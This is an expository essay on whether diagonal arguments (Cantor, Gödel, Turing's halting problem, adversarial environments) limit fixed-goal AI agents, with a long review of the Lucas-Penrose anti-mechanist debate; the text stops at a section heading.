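# Do diagonalization arguments set real limits on what fixed-goal AI agents can achieve?

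## Fixed-goal agents and the diagonal method

A diagonal argument is a mathematical proof that takes a list and builds an item missing from it, or takes a machine that answers questions and builds a question it gets wrong. Georg Cantor published one in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. Kurt Gödel used the same method in 1931 to show that no consistent set of axioms that a program can list settles every question of arithmetic. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) used it to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will keep producing results.

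Philosophers and computer scientists have since argued more broadly that if every machine gets some question wrong, then a machine that pursues one fixed goal must also have a limit, perhaps one that people do not share. John Lucas made this kind of argument about human mathematicians in 1961. Others have constructed sequences that a given predictor gets wrong and environments in which a given agent fails. Most of the proofs are correct, but how much they limit a real agent depends on the exact definitions of agent, goal and failure.

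### Agents, environments and goals

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In each turn, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two fifty-cent coins will land heads while they are still in the air. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

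A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and with fair coins it is the best one, since one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each. A longer policy keeps count of the heads. If each coin lands heads with a probability above 2/3, two heads are more likely than one, and a player who keeps count will sooner or later switch to guessing 2. Policies can also involve chance. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a map from each history to a probability distribution over the next action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The paper defines an environment as a map from a history and an action to the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

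A fixed-goal agent chooses actions to score well on one standard that does not change while the agent runs. In the coin game, the standard is dollars won. Legg and Hutter grant that the goal of a reward-maximizing agent is "in a sense" fixed, but they do not find this very limiting, because the environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. The counting player changes its guess while its goal stays the same. So a fixed goal does not imply fixed behaviour, and an argument against fixed-goal agents cannot depend on the assumption that it does.

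The standard must also specify how to weigh early reward against later reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. A common solution is discounting, in which the agent maximizes the expected value of γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …, where rᵢ is the reward in round i and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 in round 10 counts for about 0.42. When a game repeats without end, as in the later example, the average reward per round is enough.

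### Programs and complexity

A function is computable if some program that always finishes produces its values. To define "program" exactly, Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. He then turned each table into a whole number. His machine for printing 0 and 1 alternately forever has a 47-digit number beginning 31332531. Since every machine has a number, all the machines can be put in one list. And since a number can be written on a tape, one machine can read the description of another and imitate it. Turing worked out such a universal machine in detail, and an ordinary computer does the same thing when it runs a program. This matters for agents because an environment can contain an agent's program and run it to compute what the agent will do.

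Some later results depend on how simple a program or a sequence is. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the standard measure, due to Andrei Kolmogorov. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal machine. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a few instructions can print it. For a record of a million coin tosses, K is almost certainly close to a million, since no program much shorter than the record is likely to output it. Choosing a different universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, roughly the length of a program that translates between the machines. This constant can be very large, which causes problems for agents that give more weight to simpler hypotheses.

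### Flipping the diagonal

Take a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, each of which accepts a whole number and answers 0 or 1. Their answers fill a table, with the diagonal in bold:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| P2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | … |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | … |
| P4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | … |
| Flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

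The diagonal is 0, 1, 1, 0, and reversing each entry gives a new row, 1, 0, 0, 1. This row differs from P1 at input 1, from P2 at input 2, and in general from Pn at input n, so it is nowhere in the table, however many rows the table has.

The conclusion depends on where the list came from. If a program generates the list, and every program on the list always gives an answer, then the flipped row is computable too. Its n-th entry can be found by generating Pn, running it on n and reversing the answer, so the list has missed a computable row. If instead the list is defined to contain every computable row, then the flipped row is not computable, and no program can generate the list. Turing warned against confusing these two cases. The computable sequences can be put in a list, but a reader who assumes that the flipped row is computable might wrongly conclude that they cannot. No program, however,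 can sort the machines that keep producing output from those that eventually stop.

Cantor's original use of the diagonal method also applies to agents. If an agent receives no observations and picks 0 or 1 in each round, a deterministic policy is an infinite string of bits. Wyeth and colleagues point out that almost all such strings are uncomputable, so programs can carry out almost none of these policies. Comparing a real agent with "the best policy" may therefore mean comparing it with something nobody could build.

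### The halting problem

Suppose a program H takes any program p and any input x and always outputs correctly, yes or no, whether p would finish on x. We can then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p would finish when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no.

When D runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs that D finishes, and stops if H outputs that D does not finish. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. D is again the flipped diagonal, this time of a table whose rows and columns are both labeled by program texts.

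Turing asked whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. He preferred to derive the contradiction from a machine simulating itself, without flipping the diagonal, because he thought the flipping proof might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". His machine goes through the whole numbers in order, tests whether each one describes a machine that prints for ever, and for those that pass, works out the digit on the diagonal and copies it unchanged. When it reaches its own number, it must run itself up to the digit it is trying to find, which means finding that digit first, so it never gets any further.

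The theorem rules out only a program that, like H, answers every question correctly. The proof does not apply to a program that may also answer "don't know", and such a program can still be right about a great many programs.

A similar argument shows that K is not computable. If it were, a program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds n. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. For large n the total is far less than n bits, yet the program prints a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print. Therefore, no program can implement an ideal agent that weighs its hypotheses by their exact complexity.

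### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof, and a program can list everything the system proves. The system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel's first theorem concerns systems with enough arithmetic to express and check statements about computations.

A quick version uses the halting problem. Let F be a sound system of this sort, and suppose that for every program p and input x, F proved either "p finishes on x" or its negation. A program could then solve the halting problem by listing F's theorems until one of these appeared, but no program can solve the halting problem. Hence for some p and x, F proves neither. This p never finishes on x, because if it did, its run would be a finite calculation that F could check, and F would prove that p finishes. So "p never finishes on x" is true, but F has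 no proof of it.

Gödel's own proof produces a definite sentence, and its first step is to code formulas as numbers. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, give an example in which the symbol 0 has the code 6 and the equals sign has the code 5, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶, or 243,000,000. Factoring the number recovers the formula. Gödel numbered proofs in a similar way, so "y is the number of a proof of the formula with number x" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which F can express.

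Now suppose we list all formulas with one blank, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and make a table of whether F proves φₙ(m). Flipping the diagonal gives the formula "F does not prove φₓ(x)". This formula also has one blank, so it is on the list, say at number d. Filling its blank with d gives φ_d(d), which states that F does not prove φ_d(d). This is the Gödel sentence of F, called G. Livson and Prokopenko likewise describe diagonalization as applying an expression to its own encoding.

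Suppose that F proves G. Then a proof of G exists, F can check it, and F proves that F proves G. But G is equivalent to the denial of exactly that, so F also proves the denial and is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true. And if F is sound, it does not prove the negation of G either. (Soundness is more than the theorem needs. Gödel made do with a weaker condition, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a variant of the sentence for which consistency is enough.)

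The second theorem builds on that proof. The step from "F is consistent" to "F does not prove G" uses only elementary reasoning about numbers, which a system as strong as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) can carry out. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, which no consistent F does. Therefore, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

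Each theorem shows that a particular system cannot prove a particular sentence, but a machine using another system can prove it. Adding G to F as an axiom gives a system that proves G in one line, though the new system has its own Gödel sentence. Similarly, set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Lucas's argument depends on whether people are any less limited than these systems. Löb's theorem, which extends Gödel's second, is relevant to agents that have to trust successors that reason as they do.

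### An environment that plays the opposite bit

The same step works against agents, even in a simple game. In each round, the agent and the environment each choose a bit without first seeing the other's choice. The agent scores 1 if the bits match and 0 if they differ. The environment contains a copy of the agent's program, A. Before each round, it runs A on the history so far and then plays the opposite of the bit A outputs. If A is deterministic and always finishes, the agent scores 0 in every round.

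Defeating a simple agent looks less impressive, because the environment does it with a sequence that a child could predict. Against an agent that always plays 0, the environment plays 1, 1, 1, 1. Against an agent that opens with 0 and then copies the environment's last bit, it plays 1, 0, 1, 0. An agent that plays the most common bit so far, with 0 for ties, meets the same alternating sequence. Every environment built to defeat an agent A also has an agent B that gets a perfect score in it. B contains A's program, works out what A would play, and plays the reverse, so it scores 1 in every round where A scores 0. The same method produces another environment that defeats B. The program for the environment that defeats A is A plus a few instructions, so it is more complex than A by at most a small constant.

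A might try to foresee the trick and reverse its choice. David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson considered the same reply in a debate about human freedom. Michael Scriven had argued that human choices are unpredictable in principle, because a person who wishes to avoid prediction can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson agree that reversals don't help the predictor, because the avoider will violate whatever final prediction it reaches. But they point out that Scriven tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations, when the amount of work each needs to do depends on how much the other does. If the avoider runs out of time before it has copied the prediction, the predictor wins.

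In the bit game, the agent is the predictor and the environment is the avoider. In every round, the environment must run A in full and then reverse the result. If both sides have the same hardware and the same deadline, an agent that uses all of its time leaves the environment no time for the reversal.

When each player has the other's program, both face this difficulty. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) examines this case using the game Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic and predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails, but the first would have foreseen this and played tails too. No pair of choices is stable. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, both programs loop forever, much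 as Turing's machine did when it reached its own number. Wyeth and colleagues identify the same game in *The Princess Bride*, when Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned.

The result changes if the agent chooses its bit by a fair coin toss that the environment cannot see. The environment still has the agent's whole program, but whichever bit it plays, the two bits match with probability 1/2. Over many rounds the agent's average score settles at 1/2, and after 10,000 rounds it lies between 0.49 and 0.51 about 95 per cent of the time. No agent can guarantee a higher expected score against this environment. If the agent plays 1 with probability p, the environment can work out p and play the less likely bit, so the agent's expected score is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than 1/2.

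The coin toss has to be truly random. If the agent's bits come from a program and a starting value that the environment also has, the score falls back to 0. The toss must also stay hidden until the environment has moved, since otherwise the environment can hold every agent at 0. Lewis and Richardson add in a note that a randomizer makes the avoider "as unpredictable as anything else, but no more".

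Fallenstein and colleagues generalized this escape by defining a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that query the device. Suppose a program queries the device about which bit the program will return, then returns the other bit. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the device answers at random with equal odds, the program returns each bit half the time, and neither answer is false. Wyeth and colleagues show that an ordinary program can approximate such a device ever more closely, though no one can tell at any stage how close the approximation is.

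### Failing somewhere and failing where it matters

The bit game shows that for every deterministic agent that is a program, there is an environment, also a program, in which that agent scores 0 while some other agent scores 1 in every round. So no such agent succeeds in every environment. It does not follow that a particular agent fails in an environment that matters, still less that some environment defeats every agent. Scriven's argument confused the order of the quantifiers. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there is an avoider it cannot predict, but they see no reason to believe in an avoider that no predictor can predict.

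The construction works whatever the agent's goal is, because the environment just runs A's program and reverses the output. A system that rewrote its own goals every hour by some computable rule would still be a program, so it would lose in the same way. So would a person, if some program reproduced that person's choices. If diagonal arguments limit fixed-goal agents, they do so because those agents are programs, whether or not their goals are fixed.

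*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys such theorems and places the diagonal results, which construct a bad case, under "deduction" and the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all cases, under "induction". Some of the theorems collected turned out to be too specific or to rest on unstated assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out only guarantees of 100 per cent. A system without that guarantee may work nearly all the time or fail on the first day. To tell which, one needs four further facts about each result.

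The bit-reversing environment needs the agent's complete program and enough time to run it in every round. It can't guarantee that the agent scores 0 if it has only a rough description of the agent or a computer too slow to run the program in time.

An agent's failure in an environment can be attributed to the agent if another agent does better there. B gets everything right in the environment built for A, so A's failure there is due to A. In an environment that plays fair coin tosses, every agent averages 1/2, and it would be odd to count that as a defect in any of them.

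Diagonal constructions that look alike can lead to very different losses for the agent. The flipped diagonal in the table is certain to differ from P4 at input 4, but perhaps nowhere else, so an agent that used P4 to predict that row might lose only one point in a million rounds. Against the environment that runs the agent's program, the agent loses every point, unless it chooses by flipping a coin hidden from the environment, in which case it wins about half.

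Such cases occur outside the proof only when something in the world has the agent's program, or a very good model of it, and also acts against what the program is about to do. The weather doesn't do this, but a rival in a game or a market may come close, and so may an attacker with a stolen copy of the system.

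## Lucas's argument that no machine can match a mathematician

The environment in the bit game uses a copy of the agent's program to make the agent lose. A mathematician who has a machine's program can similarly use it to write down a true sentence of arithmetic that the machine will never prove. If people can do this to every machine, and nobody can do it to people, then machines have a limit that people do not share. The opposing view, which philosophers call mechanism, holds that some computer program can match the human mind, at least in mathematical reasoning.

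Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, traces the idea back to the logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1941 that once someone has made a logic machine, we can prove a theorem that it does not prove. Post took this to show that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can, but not that people aren't machines.

### Gödel's disjunction

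Gödel took up the question in a lecture to American mathematicians on 26 December 1951. He concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are arithmetical problems the mind can never solve, or both. The problems ask whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls this Gödel's disjunction and makes its idealizations explicit. "The mind" here has unlimited time and memory, proves only truths, and is considered only for its mathematical output.

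Let K be the set of all sentences that such a mind can prove. If no machine can list K, then no machine matches the mind. If some machine can list K, then K is the set of theorems of a sound formal system, which has a Gödel sentence G. The system proves neither G nor its negation, so the mind can never prove or disprove G.

The argument leaves open which alternative is true, and both may be. Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He also believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that it can solve every problem, but he did not think he could prove this. According to Koellner, Gödel thought a proof would first require solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

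### The mechanist moves first

John Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, did claim to have a proof. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism outright. In his voice, the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that I am a machine, M.
2. M follows a finite set of rules, so the arithmetical sentences it can output as true are the theorems of some formal system.
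3. I can do simple arithmetic, so this system includes simple arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's theorem, if the system is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so M cannot output G as true.
5. M is consistent.
6. I can therefore see that G is true.
7. I can do something that M cannot, so I am not M.

Randomness does not help M, although a hidden coin toss helped the agent in the bit game. Lucas lets M choose at random, for instance by counting the radium atoms that decayed in the past half-minute, as long as it chooses only between valid steps of reasoning. The formal system then covers everything M could output, and G is still not among its theorems.

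Lucas presents the argument as a game. The mechanist first names a definite machine that is supposed to be equivalent to Lucas, and Lucas works out its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist then names a better machine that proves this sentence, Lucas works out that machine's Gödel sentence, and so on. Turing had already objected, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), that beating one machine is a "petty triumph", because nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't have to. In *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, he says he is playing a matching game, not a game of one-upmanship.

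Lucas is right about this, and unlike Scriven he does not confuse the order of the quantifiers. If for every machine there is a sentence that he can see to be true but the machine cannot prove, then he is none of those machines, even if each sentence is easy for some other machine to prove.

Lucas does need to be able to do this for every machine. Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), points out that a human mechanist may be unable to think of the more complex machines, so Lucas could beat every machine the mechanist names and still prove very little. Lucas replies in *Satan stultified* (1968) that the mechanist can be Satan, and that an idealized, immortal Lucas would still find the Gödel sentence of any machine Satan specified. This is plausible, because finding the sentence is a routine procedure, but Lucas must also see that the sentence is true, which is the difficult part.

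The step from a machine to a formal system also needs care. Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud and asks why it could not convince itself of G informally, without counting this as a proof. Lucas answers that Maud's program produces its informal convictions as well as its proofs, so both belong to a larger formal system with its own Gödel sentence. This is correct if the machine never retracts anything. But the larger system includes every hunch Maud ever announces, and it is much harder to be sure that these are all consistent with one another.

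### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

The standard objection is still the one Hilary Putnam raised in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's theorem establishes only that if M is consistent, then G is true. M can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that M is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, M cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and it is not obvious that Lucas can prove it either.

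In 1961, Lucas replied that people can argue informally, from outside a system, that it is consistent. They do so for familiar systems. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, used principles that go beyond Peano arithmetic to prove it consistent. Lucas cites this proof in *The Gödelian Argument* (1996), though he grants that it depends on the consistency of those principles.

Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020), shows that anyone who could always tell whether an arbitrary formal system is consistent could also settle a large class of mathematical questions. One is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Adding the conjecture as an axiom to a basic system of true arithmetic produces a system that is consistent exactly when the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation can show that some even number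 is a counterexample, so the new system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. The same method works for any claim that every whole number has some property that a program can check.

Mathematicians don't have this power. Raatikainen notes that their confidence in consistency varies widely between systems. They are almost certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and somewhat less certain about set theory. For the strongest axioms about infinite sets, the main evidence of consistency is that nobody has found a contradiction.

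Lucas's cleverer reply is that the mechanist must vouch for the machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (1990), he compares the procedure to a university course with a qualifying examination and a final one. He asks the mechanist whether the machine, M, can prove its Gödel sentence, G. If the mechanist says yes, M is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1, and people do not assert everything, so M fails to qualify. If the mechanist says no, M cannot prove every sentence, so it is consistent. Lucas then knows that G is true although M cannot prove it, so M fails the final.

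The mechanist's assurance that M is consistent, however, would help M just as much. With that assurance as an extra premise, M can derive G in one step from the conditional it has already proved. Lucas would object that M with the extra premise is a different machine. But then he is comparing what he can prove after hearing the mechanist's answer with what M can prove without it.

Putnam also put his objection as a point about logic. Lucas can see that if M is consistent, then G is true. It does not follow that if M is consistent, Lucas can see that G is true, because M might be consistent without his knowing it. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas agrees that someone else could say this about him, but he argues that he cannot say it about himself, because as soon as he supposes that M is consistent, he sees that G follows. But he sees this only under the supposition, and M can reason from the same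 supposition to the same conclusion. Lucas would sound odd if he said, "M is consistent, but I can't see that G is true," but the remark could still be true, just as "It is raining, but I don't believe it" can be true.

### Not knowing which machine one is

Benacerraf did not just reject the argument. He also tried to work out what Gödel's theorems do imply about a person who proves only truths. Suppose that some machine W meets three conditions:

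- The person can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that everything W proves follows from things the person can prove.
- W proves everything that the person can prove.

The person can reason that whatever he proves is true, and that truths never contradict one another. Since he can also prove that all of W's theorems follow from his own, he can prove that W is consistent. But W proves everything he can prove, so W proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of this strength can do. Therefore, no machine meets all three conditions.

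Lucas would conclude that no machine can prove everything a person can. Benacerraf points out that we could equally well give up one of the other conditions. Perhaps a person is a machine but cannot find out which one. If so, Benacerraf writes, he cannot by nature obey the command to know himself. If he found a printout of his own program, he could still read it and run it, but he could not prove both that it does basic arithmetic and that he can prove all its theorems.

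Lucas thinks this kind of mechanism is empty, because a mechanist who refuses to name a machine has not made a claim worth worrying about. He also accuses Benacerraf's mechanist of omega-inconsistency. A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some whole number has a certain property but also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it. Lucas argues that programs can be numbered and that he can show, for each number, that he is not the program with that number, so it is absurd to insist that he is one of them.

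The accusation would be fair if Lucas had such an argument for every program, but each argument needs the premise that the program is consistent. If Lucas is program 5,000, he can't complete the argument against it. Lucas adds in his 1996 talk that other mathematicians and computers could help him decipher a very long program. Their help would make it easier to write down G, but he would still need a reason to believe that G is true.

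Krajewski quotes a summary that Gödel gave to the logician Hao Wang in 1972. Gödel said that, on what was known so far, a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist. People might even discover it empirically, though they could not prove that it was equivalent, or that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct. Scientists could collect strong evidence that a certain program matches a certain mathematician without having a mathematical proof. Raatikainen finds that Gödel's theorems refute only a mechanist who claims to know with mathematical certainty both that the mind is equivalent to a particular system and that this system is consistent, which hardly any mechanist needs to claim.

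### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

In *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962), C. H. Whiteley took no position on whether mechanism is true, but denied that Lucas's argument could settle it, because he thought it looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes how he applied the same kind of argument to Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so he cannot assert it consistently, and the sentence is therefore true. Anyone else can assert it without contradiction, and so can a machine that only prints that sentence.

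Lucas fails only because the sentence is about him, so his failure doesn't show that the printing machine has mathematical powers he lacks. Similarly, the agent B that beats the environment built for A need not be cleverer than A.

Lucas's defenders can fairly say that the two sentences differ, since M's Gödel sentence is about whole numbers, while Whiteley's uses the loose everyday notion of asserting something consistently. In an appendix, however, Benacerraf constructs a similar sentence from the notion that Lucas's argument needs, which is what a person can prove by any means at all. Take the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence", and assume that whatever I can prove is true. If I could prove the sentence, it would be true, and then I could not prove it. So I cannot prove it, yet this argument is itself a proof of it, which is a contradiction.

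Benacerraf admits that this contradiction also casts doubt on his own reconstruction, which relies on the same assumption. The contradiction does not arise for a formal system, because "provable in this system" has an exact definition and the proof of G assumes that the system is consistent, which the system can't prove. Lucas avoids defining an absolute notion of proof and speaks of what he can "produce as true". He says that nobody can define truth precisely, and he regards this as a fact about rational minds. But without a precise definition, the human side of his comparison is much vaguer than the machine's.

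### Adding Gödel sentences for ever

A mechanist might try adding the Gödel sentences to the machine's axioms. Call the original system F₀. Adding its Gödel sentence as an axiom gives F₁, adding the Gödel sentence of F₁ gives F₂, and so on. Since each step is mechanical, a single program can eventually print every theorem of every system in the sequence. It prints a few theorems of F₀, then a few more from F₀ and F₁, then some from F₀, F₁ and F₂, and so on.

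In *Human and Machine Logic* (1967), Good labels the combined system F_ω, where ω (omega) is the first ordinal number after all the whole numbers. After ω come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and eventually ω × ω and far larger ordinals. F_ω contains infinitely many added axioms, but a finite program generates them, so F_ω also has a Gödel sentence. Adding that sentence gives F_ω₊₁. Lucas had foreseen this in 1961, arguing that a machine with a "Gödelizing operator" is a new machine, and that he can find its Gödel sentence too.

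Good concluded that the anti-mechanist's case must rest on counting through the ordinals rather than on Gödel's theorem. Going from ω to ω + 1 is easy. But at every ordinal with no immediate predecessor, such as ω or ω + ω, someone has to write a program that collects all the earlier systems. This requires a name for the ordinal, in a notation that lets a program work back to the smaller ones. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can produce names for all the ordinals that have such names. Any scheme a program uses therefore runs out at some point, and going further takes a new idea.

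Lucas claims that people will always have the new idea. When the standard names run out, he writes, we invent new ones by ingenuity, not by following a rule. Good had already replied that if the anti-mechanist can describe how to improve any given program, someone can program the improvement, and if he can't describe it, he has given no reason to believe that he can always improve the program. Krajewski argues similarly, proving that anyone who applies Lucas's argument systematically becomes inconsistent. Suppose a program takes any machine's description and asserts that machine's Gödel sentence. Given its own description, it asserts its own Gödel sentence, which a consistent machine cannot do.

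Lucas also argues that the mechanist, not the mind, has to deal with the ordinals, since the mind only has to go one step beyond whatever system the mechanist offers. But that step is safe only if the system is consistent, which can be very hard to tell when the ordinals are large. Turing had studied sequences of systems indexed by ordinals in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), and Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962. Turing showed that whenever all whole numbers have a certain checkable property, some system just after ω proves that they do. But the expression he used for the ordinal names one only if the claim is true, so nobody can recognize it as a name without already knowing that the claim is true. The result therefore doesn't provide a way around incompleteness. Turing accepted that recognizing these names takes intuition, and he recommended putting as little strain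 on intuition as possible.

In *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), David Lewis finds the same gap in another way. He defines "Lucas arithmetic" as everything that follows from the Peano axioms by ordinary logic and one extra rule: from any set of sentences that a machine could output, infer that the set is consistent. The extra rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. If the Peano axioms are true, no machine outputs exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic, so a person who could produce them all would not be a machine. But some of the proofs are infinitely long, and checking even the finite ones requires knowing whether a given machine outputs a given set of sentences. A general method for that would solve the halting problem, and Lewis sees no reason to think that Lucas has one. Lucas can go beyond Peano arithmetic and still be a machine, as long as he cannot produce every theorem of Lucas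 arithmetic.

In *Lucas against Mechanism: a rejoinder*, Lucas answers that he doesn't need the whole of Lucas arithmetic, just one theorem for each machine the mechanist names. This makes his task easier, but less so than it seems, because the mechanist may name any machine. Lucas must therefore be able to recognize the relevant theorem for whichever machine is named, and he has not shown that he can.

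### Machines that make mistakes

The argument so far concerns machines that never withdraw a sentence they have output. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that provisionally adds unproved sentences to its axioms and drops any that turn out to cause a contradiction. Lucas objects that this machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but causes no contradiction. He also argues that if the machine chooses its new axioms by a rule, we can apply Gödel's method to that rule, and if it chooses them at random, it will not behave intelligently. He concludes that a fallible machine that corrects itself "would still be subject to Goedel's results".

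Lucas's argument overlooks programs that can withdraw claims. Consider a program that accepts every claim of the form "all whole numbers have property P", where P can be checked for any given number. It then tests the numbers one by one and withdraws a claim if it finds a counterexample. The program accepts infinitely many false claims, but it eventually withdraws each of them and never withdraws a true one. The Gödel sentence of any consistent system is true and has this form, since it amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of a certain sentence. So the program accepts the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and never withdraws it. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out because it applies to sets of sentences that a program can list, and no program can list exactly the claims that this one never withdraws.

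The program still has a limit, because we can write a sentence stating that the program will never permanently accept that very sentence. If the program does permanently accept it, the program is permanently wrong, and otherwise it misses a truth. But this sentence is about what the program does over unlimited time, and the program can still correctly accept ordinary Gödel sentences. It gives up certainty, because it cannot determine at any stage which of its current claims it will keep.

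Turing had made the general point in a 1947 lecture. He said that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent, and that several theorems show almost exactly that. But he added that the theorems do not address how much intelligence a machine can display if it is not expected to be infallible.

Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People give up a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove every sentence. He also considered a machine with a safeguard, such as a rule that whenever it proves both a sentence and its negation, it rejects the one with the longer proof. He thought this too arbitrary to count as reasoning. That rule is arbitrary, but a machine can also look for the faulty axiom and replace it, as Lucas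 says people do. A machine with contradictory beliefs also need not assert that 0 = 1 if it never carries out the derivation.

Lucas once took comfort in his critics' disagreement about where he went wrong. Some say that we may be consistent machines that cannot know it, and others that we may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski replies that the two objections complement each other, because a mathematician is either consistent or inconsistent and Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

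Lucas does not claim to be infallible, and in *This Gödel is killing me* (1976) he rejects a critic's view that his argument requires it. In the 1990 paper, he explains that a person may claim to know something if he has adequate backing for it, even though he could conceivably be wrong. By this standard, mathematicians know that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a machine can meet the same standard. If it has run for years without deriving a contradiction and understands why its axioms seem true, it has the kind of evidence that mathematicians have about their own reasoning. An agent whose fixed goal is to accept truths and avoid falsehoods would do well to act on that evidence and accept its own Gödel sentence as very probably true.

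## Penrose's argument and later versions

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). According to *Penrose on Minds and Machines* (Tieszen, 2009), he argued in the book that computation cannot, even in principle, fully explain human cognition. Critics again asked how a mathematician could know that the machine is consistent, and Penrose tried to answer them in the first half of *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second half, he suggested that consciousness depends on a quantum process in the brain that no computer can simulate.

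### An algorithm nobody can know to be sound

Penrose states Gödel's theorem in terms of programs. Let A be a program that takes a program P and an input. If A stops, this certifies that P runs for ever on that input. A is sound if all its certificates are correct.

The diagonal method then applies A to one of its own runs, much as in the halting problem. If that run stopped, A would have wrongly certified that it never stops. So if A is sound, the run never stops, and A never certifies that fact.

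Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this proof and learn something that A cannot certify. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths with "a knowably sound algorithm". Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, agrees, but notes that the mechanist can still take the unsurprising position that our reasoning may follow a sound algorithm F that we cannot prove to be sound. Gödel had made the same point in 1951.

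Penrose tries to rule this out by breaking F into axioms and rules. Mathematicians would see that each axiom is true, and they would hardly rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious, so they could see that F is sound. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and outputs yes or no after a huge calculation. A theorem of William Craig implies that some set of axioms and rules gives the same results, but those rules may be as complicated as the simulation itself, so that nobody could tell by reading them whether they are valid.

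A mathematician might still learn from brain research that their reasoning matches F. But they would then be using observations as well as F, and Chalmers points out that F combined with outside evidence can establish F's Gödel sentence without contradiction.

### Supposing that I am F

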